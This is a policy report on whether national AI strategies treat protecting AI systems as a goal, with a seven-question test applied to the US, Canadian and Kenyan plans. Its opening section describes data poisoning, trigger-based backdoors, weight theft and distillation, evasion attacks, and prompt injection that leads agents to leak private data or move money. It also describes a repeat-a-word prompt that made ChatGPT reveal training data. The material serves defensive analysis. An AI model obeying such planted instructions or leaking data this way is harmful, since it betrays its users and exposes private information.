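# How national strategies address the security of AI systems

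## What has to be protected, and from what

A national AI strategy is a government document, under any title, that deals only with artificial intelligence and covers the whole country. It sets out what the government wants from the technology and how it plans to get it. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) divides the content of these strategies into goals, approaches (the means, such as spending or regulation) and principles (the values that officials should respect). Many strategies group their goals and actions under a few main headings, or pillars, such as research, skills and adoption. Canada published what many observers regard as the first national strategy in 2017, and China and Finland followed that year. The early documents dealt mostly with research funding, talent and broad ethical commitments, while newer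 ones give more weight to computing power, control over data and safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, treats a published strategy as a sign of policy intent rather than of progress.

A government can write a full national strategy without mentioning AI security. AI security means protecting AI systems, including their models, data and hardware, from theft, tampering and disruption by people who mean harm.

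### The parts of an AI system and how attackers reach them

Developers train most current AI systems by running a program that adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a set of examples, the training data, well enough. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Ordinary software surrounds the weights. In use, the model takes in text, images or sensor readings, and it may use tools such as an email account or a database. All of this runs on chips, servers and networks, and an attacker can target any part of it.

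Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples to control part of what a model learns. It does not always require a break-in, because developers take much of their data from the public internet. The simplest form makes the model worse at everything, while targeted poisoning spoils its answers on a few chosen cases. An attacker can also plant a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as a small mark in the corner of an image, and then do what the attacker wants. The catalogue of attacks on machine learning maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) includes forms of poisoning that work even when the attacker cannot control the examples' labels.

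Training data can also leak, including from the trained model. In November 2023 researchers reported that telling ChatGPT to repeat a word forever made it reproduce memorised training data, including personal details. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, cites the case in guidance it wrote with agencies from ten other countries. A related attack, membership inference, reveals only whether a particular record was in the training set, but if the model was trained solely on cancer patients' records, that is enough to reveal a person's diagnosis.

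Someone who steals a model's weights copies a file. The owner still has the model but cannot get the copy back by changing passwords. An attacker who can write to the file can alter the model's behaviour directly. An attacker without access to the file can still copy the model by sending it a great many questions and training a replica on the answers, a technique called distillation. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a competitor that queries an insurer's quotation model until it can build an approximate copy. Stealing knowledge of a model also helps with other attacks. NIST explains that attackers who know a model's inner workings can mount stronger attacks on it, and that inputs crafted to fool one model may fool another.

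Some of the code that trains and runs a model comes from third-party libraries, which are often open source, and from ready-made models that a buyer adapts. Someone who controls part of that code can plant a backdoor without changing the data. The risk is greatest when an organisation outsources training to a party with more computing power.

Other attacks target models already in use. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so slightly that a person notices nothing odd, but the model gets it wrong. In well-known cases, vision systems have read stop signs as speed limit signs. In prompt injection, which works on models that read text, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. Developers still have no complete fix for this. The damage depends on what the model can access. *Establishing the shared foundations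 for collective AI security*, a post on the OECD's AI policy blog, describes an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision) connected to email, calendars and payment tools. Hidden instructions could lead it to share private information or move its user's money. If the attacker adds malicious text to the agent's stored memory, the harm continues in later sessions.

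The lowest layer to protect is the machines the AI system runs on. An intruder who wipes the servers, or a saboteur who cuts their power, stops the AI system and everything else running on them. One attack on this layer, the energy-latency attack, is specific to machine learning. Someone with only ordinary user access sends the model inputs that take unusual amounts of time and electricity to process.

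Security specialists classify attacks by which of three properties they damage. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can access the data and the model. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with them and that the system does what its owner intended. Availability means that users can reach the system when they need it. NIST classifies attacks in the same way, but follows its research field in listing breaches of confidentiality, including model copying, under "privacy". It leaves ordinary break-ins to older catalogues, but theft of a weights file and sabotage of servers fit the same scheme.

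| Part of the system | Attack | Property damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poisoning | Integrity, or availability if the model becomes useless |
| Training data | Drawing out records through the model | Confidentiality |
| Weights | Theft of the file | Confidentiality |
| Weights | Copying through outputs | Confidentiality |
| Weights | Tampering | Integrity or availability |
| Code | Planting a backdoor | Integrity |
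| Inputs in use | Evasion | Integrity |
| Text and tools in use | Prompt injection | Any of the three |
| Computers | Sabotage, energy-latency attacks | Availability |

Prompt injection can damage any of the three because the hidden instructions can direct the system to do anything, such as leak a file, falsify a summary or stop working. The table also shows why a chapter on data protection, which many governments already have, is a poor substitute for one on AI security. Data protection law deals mainly with personal information and offers little protection against a stolen model or a misread road sign.

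### What ordinary cybersecurity covers

Much of this work is familiar, and the Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to start with the measures they already apply to their other systems. Poisoning and model theft are both harder when the repositories that hold training data have strong login checks and few people have privileged access. Logs can show an unusual run of repetitive prompts, which may be an automated attack. An organisation that discovers poisoning can restore a clean backup of the training data and retrain, though storing and retraining large models is expensive.

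AI systems differ from conventional software in that nobody writes a learned model's behaviour line by line. In conventional software, a vulnerability is usually a mistake in the code that an engineer can correct once it is found. NIST's draft guide *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) describes AI vulnerabilities as more dependent on context than those of other computer systems, and harder to predict, find and diagnose. Some are inherent in the model or its training data, so there may be no single faulty line to fix.

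Developers also cannot rely on proof that a system is secure. Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions, but NIST points out that the machine-learning algorithms in common use have no comparable proofs, and that researchers have begun to find mathematical limits on how well some popular defences can ever work. Defenders therefore adopt what seems to work in practice, and stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences. Even good defences have drawbacks. One of the most promising against evasion is to train the model on doctored inputs with the correct labels, which tends to lower its accuracy on normal inputs.

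The long list of possible attacks does not settle how much governments should worry about them. Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues, in *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, reviewed a decade of work up to the end of 2023 for the UK government. They found that most academic experiments took place in laboratories and under unrealistic assumptions. For example, 60 per cent of the papers assumed that the attacker had complete knowledge of the model. They found no defence that anyone had evaluated in real use. NIST, however, holds that researchers and attackers have shown that such attacks work under real-world conditions, and that the attacks are growing more sophisticated. Both can be right. A high success rate in a laboratory is weak evidence of how often a bank will face the same attack. But the review ended before agents with access to email and payments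 became common, and prompt injection requires no inside knowledge, only a document that the model will read.

### Four goals that share one word

When policy documents discuss AI, they use "security" for at least four goals. Megas and colleagues label three of them Secure (protecting AI systems), Defend (using AI to protect networks) and Thwart (resisting attackers who use AI). The fourth is preventing harm that AI systems themselves cause, which most specialists call AI safety.

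A hospital might use a model to flag chest scans that may show a tumour. Protecting the system means keeping outsiders from adding mislabelled scans to the training data, copying the model's weights, extracting patients' records or shutting down the servers.

The model can also do harm without an attacker. It may miss tumours in patients from groups that hardly appear in its training scans, or start making mistakes after the hospital buys a different scanner. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) describes a similar medical system that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because of its biases.

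The hospital's IT staff may also use AI for cyber defence, such as a separate tool that picks out the few network alerts that matter from thousands. This tool protects the payroll and the appointment system, and perhaps the diagnostic model, but it would be just as useful in a hospital without one. Criminals, in turn, may use a language model to write convincing emails that trick nurses into giving up their passwords. The hospital has to prepare for these attacks even if it has never bought an AI product.

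Barbara Cuthill, a co-author of the Cyber AI Profile, said in a NIST news release that every organisation will eventually have to deal with all three goals, Secure, Defend and Thwart. The goals support one another, because an AI tool that watches the network is itself an AI system that needs protection. But funding one does not achieve the others. A government could spend heavily on AI for its cyber defenders and on warnings about AI-written fraud, and still leave the hospital's model open to anyone who can edit its training data.

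Safety and security are harder to keep apart, because a failure of one often leads to a failure of the other. If an intruder tampers with the hospital's model and it begins to miss tumours, patients suffer the same harm as they would from an accidental error. But the two need different remedies, as Lin and colleagues show with an old problem in communications. A sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, so that the receiver can tell if noise on the line has changed anything. Someone who deliberately rewrites the message can also recalculate the checksum, so guarding against tampering requires a secret key. Similarly, the hospital can estimate its model's everyday error rate by testing it on a thousand ordinary scans, but the test won't reveal a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of them.

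Specialists disagree about whether misuse is a security problem or a safety problem. Lin and colleagues separate the two by intent, so they count a user deliberately tricking a model past its safeguards as a security problem. They note that the *International AI Safety Report*, a large expert assessment, counts malicious use under safety. A more practical test for someone reading a strategy is what happened to the system. If a fraudster uses an intact model to write scam letters, nobody has stolen, altered or disabled the model, so the problem belongs with safety even though the fraudster is malicious. Tricking a model past its safeguards remains a mixed case under either rule, because the user attacks the system in order to misuse it.

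### The American definition and the Chinese word

The official US definition of "AI security" is in section 6(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June directive on AI in the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. The memorandum defines the term as "the application of appropriate protection mechanisms across the AI technology stack" to preserve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems from design through deployment. The stack includes chips, servers, cloud services and networks, the systems that collect and label data, the models, the measures that protect them, and the applications built on top.

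This definition covers nearly everything in the table above and clearly belongs to the first of the four goals. Unlike the researchers' definitions, it does not mention an attacker. Lin and colleagues require an intentional attack, and Martinez del Rincon and colleagues considered only risks with "a malicious intent and a willing attacker". Under the American wording, a data centre that goes offline because of a faulty cable has arguably suffered a loss of AI security. The definition applies only for the purposes of the memorandum, so it does not bind hospitals.

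NSPM-11 covers one part of government, so it is not a national AI strategy, but it has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The duty to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems falls under assurance, so a reader skimming the headings for the word "security" would miss it.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security", so translators have to choose. In 2025 Chinese regulators issued a national standard for services that generate text, images and other content, with the word "security" in its English title. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, chose "safety" when it translated the standard in May 2026 as the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). The translator explained that the text deals mainly with accidents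 and unforeseen problems, and much less with sabotage.

The contents partly bear that out. The standard's content rules bar a provider from collecting training data from a source if more than 5 per cent of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy", and require at least 90 per cent of sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. But the standard also requires providers to audit their code for vulnerabilities and regularly inspect their models for backdoors, which is AI security in the strict sense, so neither "safety" nor "security" fits the whole document. CSET's translation of the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019) uses "security" for the same word in most of the text.

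In official Chinese use, "security" has an even broader meaning. Hellström's entry *Security* in the China Media Project's dictionary of political terms lists political, economic and cultural security and social stability among the things state security covers. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) has a passage on the "security implications" of AI that begins with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which an English-speaking specialist would class as safety or ethics.

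The ambiguity can mislead readers in both directions. In December 2024, leading Chinese AI companies signed a pledge that used *anquan* in its Chinese version and "safety" in its English version. Some Western observers believe that China has come to share their concerns about AI risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) presents the pledge as an example of imagined convergence and urges caution. Readers make the opposite mistake when they see "security" in a translated title and assume that the document protects models, even though most of its clauses govern what the models may say. A word search cannot show whether the individual measures guard an AI system against an attacker, so someone has to read them.

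## Testing whether a strategy makes AI security a goal

A fixed set of questions makes this reading quicker and lets two readers see exactly where they disagree. The seven questions below are this report's own test and have no official standing. They apply to one strategy item at a time, where an item is a separately named goal or action.

| Line | Question | Not enough for a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Does the government name AI systems, models or their data as what it wants to protect? | A promise of "secure AI" |
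| Heading | Does this protection have its own heading or listed action? | A sentence in the foreword |
| Threat | Does the item mention an attacker or a kind of attack? | "Risks" in general |
| Measure | Does the item contain a step that an outsider could later check? | "Strengthen" or "promote" |
| Body | Does the item name who is responsible? | "The government" |
| Deadline | Does the step have a date? | The years the strategy covers |
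| Money | Does the step have a sum or a budget line? | The total for the whole strategy |

To pass the asset line, an item must identify an AI system, a model or its data as the thing being protected. If it doesn't, the other answers don't matter, however much funding the item has. If an item passes both the asset line and the heading line, AI security is a goal of the strategy. The threat and the measure show whether officials had a particular danger in mind and a way to reduce it. A responsible body, a deadline and funding make action more likely but don't guarantee it.

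All the answers have to come from the same item in the strategy. Otherwise a reader can combine a threat from the foreword, an agency from the chapter on research and a budget from the chapter on skills into a commitment that the strategy does not contain. Adding up the yeses is also a bad idea, because a vague promise with a deadline is weaker than a precise measure without one. A government whose strategy does poorly on the test may still address the security of its AI systems in a cybersecurity strategy, a defence plan or a law.

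### What the best available count measures

In August 2026, Faveri and Bhasin published the best count of what national AI strategies contain. They checked 205 countries, including some that are not UN members, and found 95 with a national AI strategy by the end of 2025. They then dropped strategies that were not publicly available or not in English, which left 74. They included both the old and new versions of updated strategies, so the 74 are documents rather than countries.

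To be included, a document had to deal only with AI and cover the whole country. This excluded general digital strategies and plans for a single sector, such as the AI strategy of Canada's defence department and armed forces.

Faveri and Bhasin read the strategies to see which themes came up, built a codebook from those themes, and then read every strategy again to look for each code. When they found one, they copied the supporting passage into a spreadsheet, which is worth doing for the seven-line test too. They then scored each code 1 if it was present in a strategy and 0 if it was absent, so a passing sentence counts as much as a funded programme.

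National security is a goal in 15 of the 74 strategies, or 20 per cent. That is rare among goals, since building national capacity appears in 61 strategies, becoming an AI leader in 59 and human rights in 23. Support for national AI research appears in 71 strategies and ethical AI use in 68, but comparing national security with these overstates the contrast a little, because the codebook lists research support under approaches and ethical use under principles.

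The figure of 15 could be too high or too low as a measure of AI security. The code's full name is "Ensure National Security and Law and Order", and a government that wants AI for its police or border guards could fit it without protecting any AI models. The codebook has no code for cybersecurity and none for protecting models or training data from attackers. The nearest is "Ensure Safety and Security", a specific code under the approach of developing human-centred AI. Faveri and Bhasin give no figure for it in their text, and it combines safety with security, which a reader looking for AI security has to separate.

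Security can also appear among the principles, which include codes for privacy, data protection and "safe and responsible AI". Faveri and Bhasin describe Spain's 2024 plan as building privacy and cybersecurity into public trust, and cite this as an example of agreement on ethical AI use. So at least some cybersecurity material seems to be counted in the figure of 68 and not in the figure of 15.

Other security work is outside the sample. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that national security may appear less often than expected because governments write separate strategies for it, and they cite Canada's 2026 Defence Industrial Strategy, which discusses AI throughout. The count would miss the American definition of AI security in NSPM-11 for a similar reason.

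The analysis covers only 74 of the 95 strategies, which adds more uncertainty. If all 21 missing strategies had national security as a goal, the share would rise to 38 per cent, and if none did, it would fall to 16 per cent. It is unclear how many were left out because of language, since the paper's text gives 11 but its list of countries marks 20 as non-English. In addition, 46 of the 74 documents date from 2021 or earlier, before chatbots became mass-market products. Faveri and Bhasin expect that the low figure for national security may change as governments update their strategies amid rising international tensions.

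*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) sorts the contents of strategies into twelve objectives and finds national security in 45 per cent of the strategies, most prominently in those of the United States, China and countries aligned with them. That is more than twice Faveri and Bhasin's share and above the 38 per cent that their missing documents could produce, so the two surveys must differ in which strategies they cover or in what they count as national security. A count of AI security could borrow the 2025 survey's method of scoring how intensely a strategy pursues an objective as well as whether the objective is there. By that measure, many strategies that mention ethics do little about it.

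*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) compares frameworks from the European Union, the United States, China and the engineering association IEEE. In the Chinese documents, mentions of "security and controllability" rose by 38 per cent between 2017 and 2023. This category covers both protection and keeping AI under control, so the increase could come from either. It is even harder to interpret because *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security". Mentions could also increase without any increase in security measures.

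### Three strategies on the seven lines

The United States, Canada and Kenya are useful to compare because they have very different things to protect. American companies build the most capable public models. Canada has one company that its government counts among the few in the world building frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of capability. Kenya has no company building frontier models.

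The table shows scores for three items from the US AI Action Plan of July 2025, the item in Canada's 2026 strategy that comes closest to an AI security goal, and the cybersecurity objective in Kenya's strategy for 2025 to 2030. "Arguable" means that two careful readers could answer that line differently.

| Line | US: protecting AI innovations | US: secure-by-design AI | US: incident response | Canada: secure government systems | Kenya: objective 1.5 |
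|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Arguable | Yes |
| Heading | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| Threat | Yes | Yes | Arguable | No | Arguable |
| Measure | Arguable | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Body | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Arguable |
| Deadline | No | No | No | No | No |
| Money | No | No | No | No | No |

Kenya's objective does better on this test than anything in Canada's strategy, even though Canada has more advanced models to protect. Three documents are far too few to show a pattern, but they suggest that having a frontier company is neither necessary nor sufficient for a government to write about protecting models.

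### The US AI Action Plan

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan has three pillars, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The pillar with "security" in its name deals mostly with export controls and the dangers that powerful models may pose. The three items in the table come from the innovation and infrastructure pillars.

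The item on protecting commercial and government AI innovations has a single action. The Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are to work with leading American developers so that companies can protect their innovations from hackers, insiders and other threats. The asset is clear enough, because the White House lists AI systems alongside companies, talent and intellectual property. It is harder to judge whether the action has been carried out, because officials could hold a few meetings with developers and say they had done it, and an outsider would have trouble proving them wrong.

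Readers may also disagree about how much the item covers. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, a law firm's analysis, treats it as a response to the theft of intellectual property and trade secrets. On that reading, the item covers theft of a model's weights but not poisoning of its training data. The plan's wording, "security risks" to "systems", is broad enough to cover both. The item does not mention weights; the plan discusses them instead in a passage encouraging open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

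The item on secure by design, which means that developers build in protection from the start, does best of the three. It mentions data poisoning and privacy attacks, and it assigns the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, to publish a standard on AI assurance. People can check whether that standard exists. The item's other action, for the Department of Defense to keep refining its AI frameworks and toolkits, is so open-ended that it would be hard to fail.

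The disagreement here is about who has to act. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop (2025) reported that the plan calls on industry to adopt secure-by-design standards. A neighbouring item on critical infrastructure supports this reading, because it calls for secure-by-design systems in all safety-critical uses of AI. But both actions under the secure-by-design heading are for defence and intelligence bodies. The policy therefore covers the whole economy if scored on its introductions, but only the national security agencies if scored on its actions. Scoring the actions is safer, because people can later hold the government to them.

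The incident response item's stated purpose is to limit the damage to critical services when AI systems fail, and either an intruder or an ordinary bug could cause the failure. One reader could therefore classify the item as AI safety. Another could classify it as AI security, since it includes an action on sharing information about AI vulnerabilities, which matters mainly because attackers exploit them. The measure itself should be clear to both. The plan calls for changes to the incident playbooks of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main civilian cyber agency, so that they cover AI systems and require security chiefs to consult their organisations' AI chiefs.

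Some of the plan's most concrete security measures are in other items:

- a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, through which critical infrastructure sectors would share information on threats to AI security
- technical standards for high-security data centres that can resist the most capable foreign states, for military and intelligence use
- a research programme that includes adversarial robustness, the ability of a model to withstand inputs crafted to fool it
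- checks by CAISI for backdoors in AI systems from adversary countries that Americans use

The White House put the information-sharing centre under the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, so a reader who looked only for headings about protecting AI would miss it.

None of these items has a deadline or a funding amount. White House officials expected to carry out the plan's policies within six to twelve months, according to a law firm's summary, Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). That would have meant July 2026 at the latest. But this was an expectation for the plan as a whole, so officials would not miss a deadline if one of these items were late.

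### Canada's "AI for All"

Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), with the subtitle "AI for All", came out on 4 June 2026. It includes more than C$2 billion in spending, some of it already announced, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*. Its six pillars are:

1. protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy
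2. empowering Canadians
3. powering shared prosperity
4. building a sovereign AI foundation, which covers computing power, data and talent
5. scaling Canadian AI companies
6. building partnerships and alliances

No pillar is about protecting AI systems from attackers, and neither is any heading below them.

The most promising heading is in the first pillar, "Ensure Canadian AI Infrastructure is Safe and Trustworthy". Most of the actions under it concern AI safety and consumer information, including C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a certificate for trustworthy products and work on marking AI-generated content. One action promises protection from cyber and national security threats, but these are threats "from advanced AI systems", and the protection is for Canadians and critical systems. Another supports AI tools for cyber defence and fraud prevention. In the terms of NIST's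 draft profile, these two actions belong to Thwart and Defend, and the strategy has almost nothing under Secure.

The candidate in the table comes from the fourth pillar, where the government promises to invest in "secure digital systems" for its own operations, including sovereign cloud, AI, cyber and quantum initiatives. The asset line is arguable. AI is on the list, which supports a yes, but a reader could also take "secure" to describe government computing in general and the section to be about keeping infrastructure in Canadian hands. The heading line is arguable too, because the promise is worded like the strategy's listed actions but has no heading of its own. The promise mentions no attack, agency, date or funding amount.

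Canada's strategy largely aims to protect its AI from foreign control. It warns against relying on platforms that a foreign government could restrict or withdraw. Some readers would count this as a threat to availability, since a hospital that loses its model is affected in much the same way whether a saboteur or a foreign government switched it off. But it fits the definition of AI security only if the foreign government means harm. Most of the measures that follow, such as more Canadian data centres, would do little against an intruder, who could still easily steal from a data centre in Ontario if its login checks were weak.

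Two other passages could be mistaken for AI security measures. The government calls Canadian foundation models (large models that others adapt for many tasks) "strategic assets", but the related actions are about keeping model development in Canada, exporting the models and supporting safety research. The strategy also includes C$159 million for programmes that protect intellectual property, but these help small firms own and sell their ideas, and the strategy does not connect them with preventing the theft of model weights.

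Canada's funding for health data shows why all the answers must come from one item. Canada will spend C$100 million to link "secure, private and standardized datasets" for clinical trials and health research. The spending is meant to make data easier to use, and the strategy does not set aside any of it for security, but a hasty reader could still tick asset, measure and money. Linking the datasets may even make them a more attractive target.

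Canada wants 60 per cent of businesses to use AI by 2034 and a new public supercomputer by 2031. The lack of numerical targets and dates for AI security is therefore hard to attribute to a general reluctance to set them.

### Kenya's strategy

Kenya's ministry for the digital economy launched its strategy on 27 March 2025, according to Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *Kenya launches national AI strategy* (2025). Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) has three pillars: digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. Four supporting themes cover governance, talent, investment and ethics.

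The infrastructure pillar of Kenya's strategy calls for strong cybersecurity "to safeguard digital systems, AI models, and sensitive data from malicious threats". This clearly meets the asset line of the test, and Canada's strategy has no similar sentence. The OECD, whose online database summarises national AI policies, describes Kenya's strategy as safeguarding national interests through data sovereignty, cybersecurity measures and ethical oversight. That summary doesn't mention protecting AI models, so anyone scoring a strategy should work from the full text.

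Objective 1.5 turns the sentence into actions. The government wants a task force to respond to new "AI-specific" threats, and systems in critical sectors to detect and respond to them. Unlike the American and Canadian items, the objective also includes a target, a 100 per cent pass rate on cybersecurity audits. However, it does not specify which organisations would be audited or who would audit them, and the pass rate would not show how demanding the audits were.

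A second candidate in the data pillar, Project 2.2.4, would use encryption and login checks to protect sensitive data while giving more people access to it. A reader could count this as protection for training data, because the techniques are specific and the pillar's purpose is to supply data for AI. The project would help against theft, but less against poisoning by someone who is allowed to add data.

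Whether the strategy names a responsible body is arguable, because the task force would sit inside a National Cybersecurity Operation Centre that was itself only a proposal. On a strict reading, the task force is also the measure, so another body would have to be responsible for creating it. The strategy's tables have columns for objectives, projects, outcomes and indicators, but none for a responsible body, a deadline or a cost. A few project descriptions include deadlines, such as three data centres within five years, but those under objective 1.5 do not.

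The threat is the hardest line to score. "AI-specific threats" could mean attacks on AI systems, such as a poisoned model, or attacks that criminals carry out with AI, such as automated phishing. The sentence about safeguarding models supports the first reading, but other passages support the second. The strategy's list of challenges describes criminals using AI for phishing and hacking, and the next objective uses "AI threats" to refer to misinformation. If the second reading is right, the task force could do everything the strategy requires without ever examining a model. Kenya's drafters could have removed the doubt by writing "threats to AI systems".

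## Why few national strategies have a section on it

Nobody has yet established why so few national AI strategies deal with AI security. Faveri and Bhasin traced which themes the strategies share and when each one spread, but they describe the causes as underexplored. We can still test an explanation by working out what a country's documents would look like if it were true, then checking them. Documents from the United States, Canada, Kenya, Japan and France show that several popular explanations cannot fully account for the omission, but they are too few to show how much each explanation contributes.

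### Countries with no frontier developer

Most countries have no company that trains frontier models, so they have no weights that a foreign intelligence service would go to great trouble to steal. This does not fully explain why few national strategies discuss protecting models. The United States fits the explanation, since it has frontier developers and its strategy covers the subject, but Canada's strategy omits it even though the country has such a company, and Kenya's includes it even though the country has none.

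The explanation also covers only one kind of attack. A ministry that rents a chatbot from a foreign company holds no weights, but its staff give the chatbot emails and documents, any of which could contain hidden instructions (prompt injection). The exposure can be large. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describes a government AI system called GENAI that serves 180,000 public employees, and the government intends to add AI agents. The plan also promises rules for public bodies that adopt agents. Those rules would be a natural place to address prompt injection.

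A country can also own valuable data without owning a frontier model. Japan's plan relies heavily on "vertical AI", systems specialised for one field, such as shipbuilding, and built on its workers' unwritten know-how. A foreign competitor might badly want that data, and the Cabinet Office mentions the risk that trade secrets will leak. A country without a frontier developer therefore has good reason to leave out an expensive programme for guarding weights, but that doesn't justify leaving out AI security altogether.

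### The ministries that write the strategies

Another explanation is that economic and digital ministries write the strategies. Their officials are responsible for growth and adoption, and the people who deal with cyberattacks work elsewhere. In France, the minister for AI and digital affairs is attached to the economy ministry, while the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security coordinates cybersecurity policy. But the division is not complete in practice. After attackers took the personal data of 3.5 million households from the sports ministry, the member of parliament Bernhardt put a written question about the cybersecurity of public bodies to the AI minister (*Stratégie de l'État en matière de cybersécurité des administrations publiques*).

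If authorship matters, plans that security officials help write should be more likely to cover AI security. The US AI Action Plan is consistent with that, since it has several AI security items and a national security adviser signed it. An online copy posted by Chiang shows three signatories: the president's science adviser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio as national security adviser. Kenya counts against the explanation, because its digital economy ministry launched a strategy that promises to safeguard AI models.

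The main cybersecurity item in Japan's second plan lists twelve responsible bodies, including the police and the Ministry of Defense, so security officials very probably had a say in it. Yet nearly all of the item is about using AI to find weaknesses in other systems and resisting attackers who use AI, which NIST's draft profile calls Defend and Thwart. It largely omits the protection of AI systems themselves, which the profile calls Secure. Involving security ministries may be necessary in some countries, but it isn't always enough, because they too can think of AI mainly as a weapon or a tool.

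### Cybersecurity and defence strategies

Faveri and Bhasin suggest that national security appears in few AI strategies because governments write about it in other documents. If the same is true of AI security, recent cybersecurity strategies would probably list AI systems among the things they protect. The asset question from the seven-line test also applies to those strategies.

| Cybersecurity strategy | Are AI systems something to protect? | Other roles for AI |
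|---|---|---|
| United States, March 2026 | Yes | A tool for defenders; foreign AI platforms as a danger |
| France, January 2026 | Doubtful | A technology that amplifies risk |
| Japan, December 2025 | Unclear | A tool for attackers |

The reason is clearest in the American strategy. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) promises, in the fifth of its six pillars, to secure "the data, infrastructure, and models that underpin U.S. leadership in AI". The whole document is seven pages long, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026), and AI systems share their pillar with cryptocurrencies and quantum computing. The White House attached no agency, date or sum to the promise and left action and resources to later documents.

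In March 2026 the White House also published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. The law firm Goodwin lists its seven objectives, which range from protecting children to overriding state AI laws, and none is about protecting AI systems. The US government therefore covered the subject in its cyber document that month but left it out of the headings of its AI document, which fits Faveri and Bhasin's suggestion. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is the exception, because it is an AI document that covers the subject.

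France published its strategy on 29 January 2026, with 14 objectives, according to MLex's *France shares five-year national cybersecurity strategy* (2026). The French government's *National Cybersecurity Strategy 2026–2030* lists AI and quantum computers in its opening pages as technologies that make existing risks worse. A later pillar, on keeping control of the country's "digital foundations", gives communication networks, operating systems, the cloud and software applications as examples of what attackers target, but not AI. The table has "doubtful" rather than "no" because the list is only illustrative and a model is a kind of software, so a generous reader could include AI.

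In France, the cybersecurity strategy and the AI strategy could easily both omit the security of AI systems, each on the assumption that the other covers it. *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, from the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, places the agency's own work on the subject within the national AI strategy, whose latest stage dates from February 2025.

The Japanese cabinet adopted a five-year cybersecurity strategy on 23 December 2025, the same day as its first AI plan. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts New Cybersecurity Strategy* reports the government's concern about attacks that use AI, but this short news report is not enough to establish whether the strategy also covers attacks on AI systems. The AI plan has a section on coordination with other national plans, but its two examples are the plans for science and for the digital society, not the cybersecurity strategy.

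Some of Japan's most specific work on AI security is in neither kind of strategy. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications runs a cybersecurity programme with a supplementary budget of 2.15 billion yen, divided into "AI for Security" and "Security for AI". Under the second, it lists malicious inputs and poisoned training data, and plans guidelines for developing AI securely. The budget also pays for joint research with American institutions and for collecting threat information, so only part of it goes to protecting AI. The EU-Japan Centre's *Japanese policy and regulatory developments February 2026* (2026) lists a public consultation on draft technical guidelines for AI security separately from the AI plan.

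Defence documents give mixed support to the idea that countries cover AI security outside their national AI strategies. NSPM-11, the US memorandum on AI in national security bodies, has the fullest official definition of AI security in any of these countries. But the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research's *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* reports that most national AI documents leave out security and defence or barely touch on them. Only a handful have a section on the subject, and governments have written even fewer strategies devoted to AI in security and defence. Most countries therefore have no such strategy that could cover AI security, though a general defence strategy still could.

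Three strategies, with only one clear yes among them, are too few to estimate a rate. The explanation works for the United States, but applying it to another country requires finding the corresponding document there.

### Copied language and drafting guides

Faveri and Bhasin argue that the earliest strategies, which focused on research, talent and ethics, set the language that later governments adopted, and that strategies grew more alike after 2020. If copying explains why few strategies cover AI security, later strategies should omit the same topics as the early ones, especially in countries with few AI policy specialists.

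Copying a regional strategy evidently does not stop a government from including AI security in its own. Of the three regions that Faveri and Bhasin studied, Africa is the one where national strategies follow the regional strategy most closely. They suggest that many governments there have limited capacity and use the African Union's strategy as a blueprint. Kenya's strategy is one of their examples, because its ambition to become Africa's leading AI hub echoes the continental priorities. Yet Kenya's is also the strategy that explicitly promises to protect AI models. If a regional blueprint covered AI security, copying could even help to spread it to national strategies.

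Similarity between strategies is weak evidence of copying, because governments that face the same technology at the same time may reach the same conclusions independently, as Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge in their discussion of method. Copying also cannot explain why the first strategies left out the security of AI systems.

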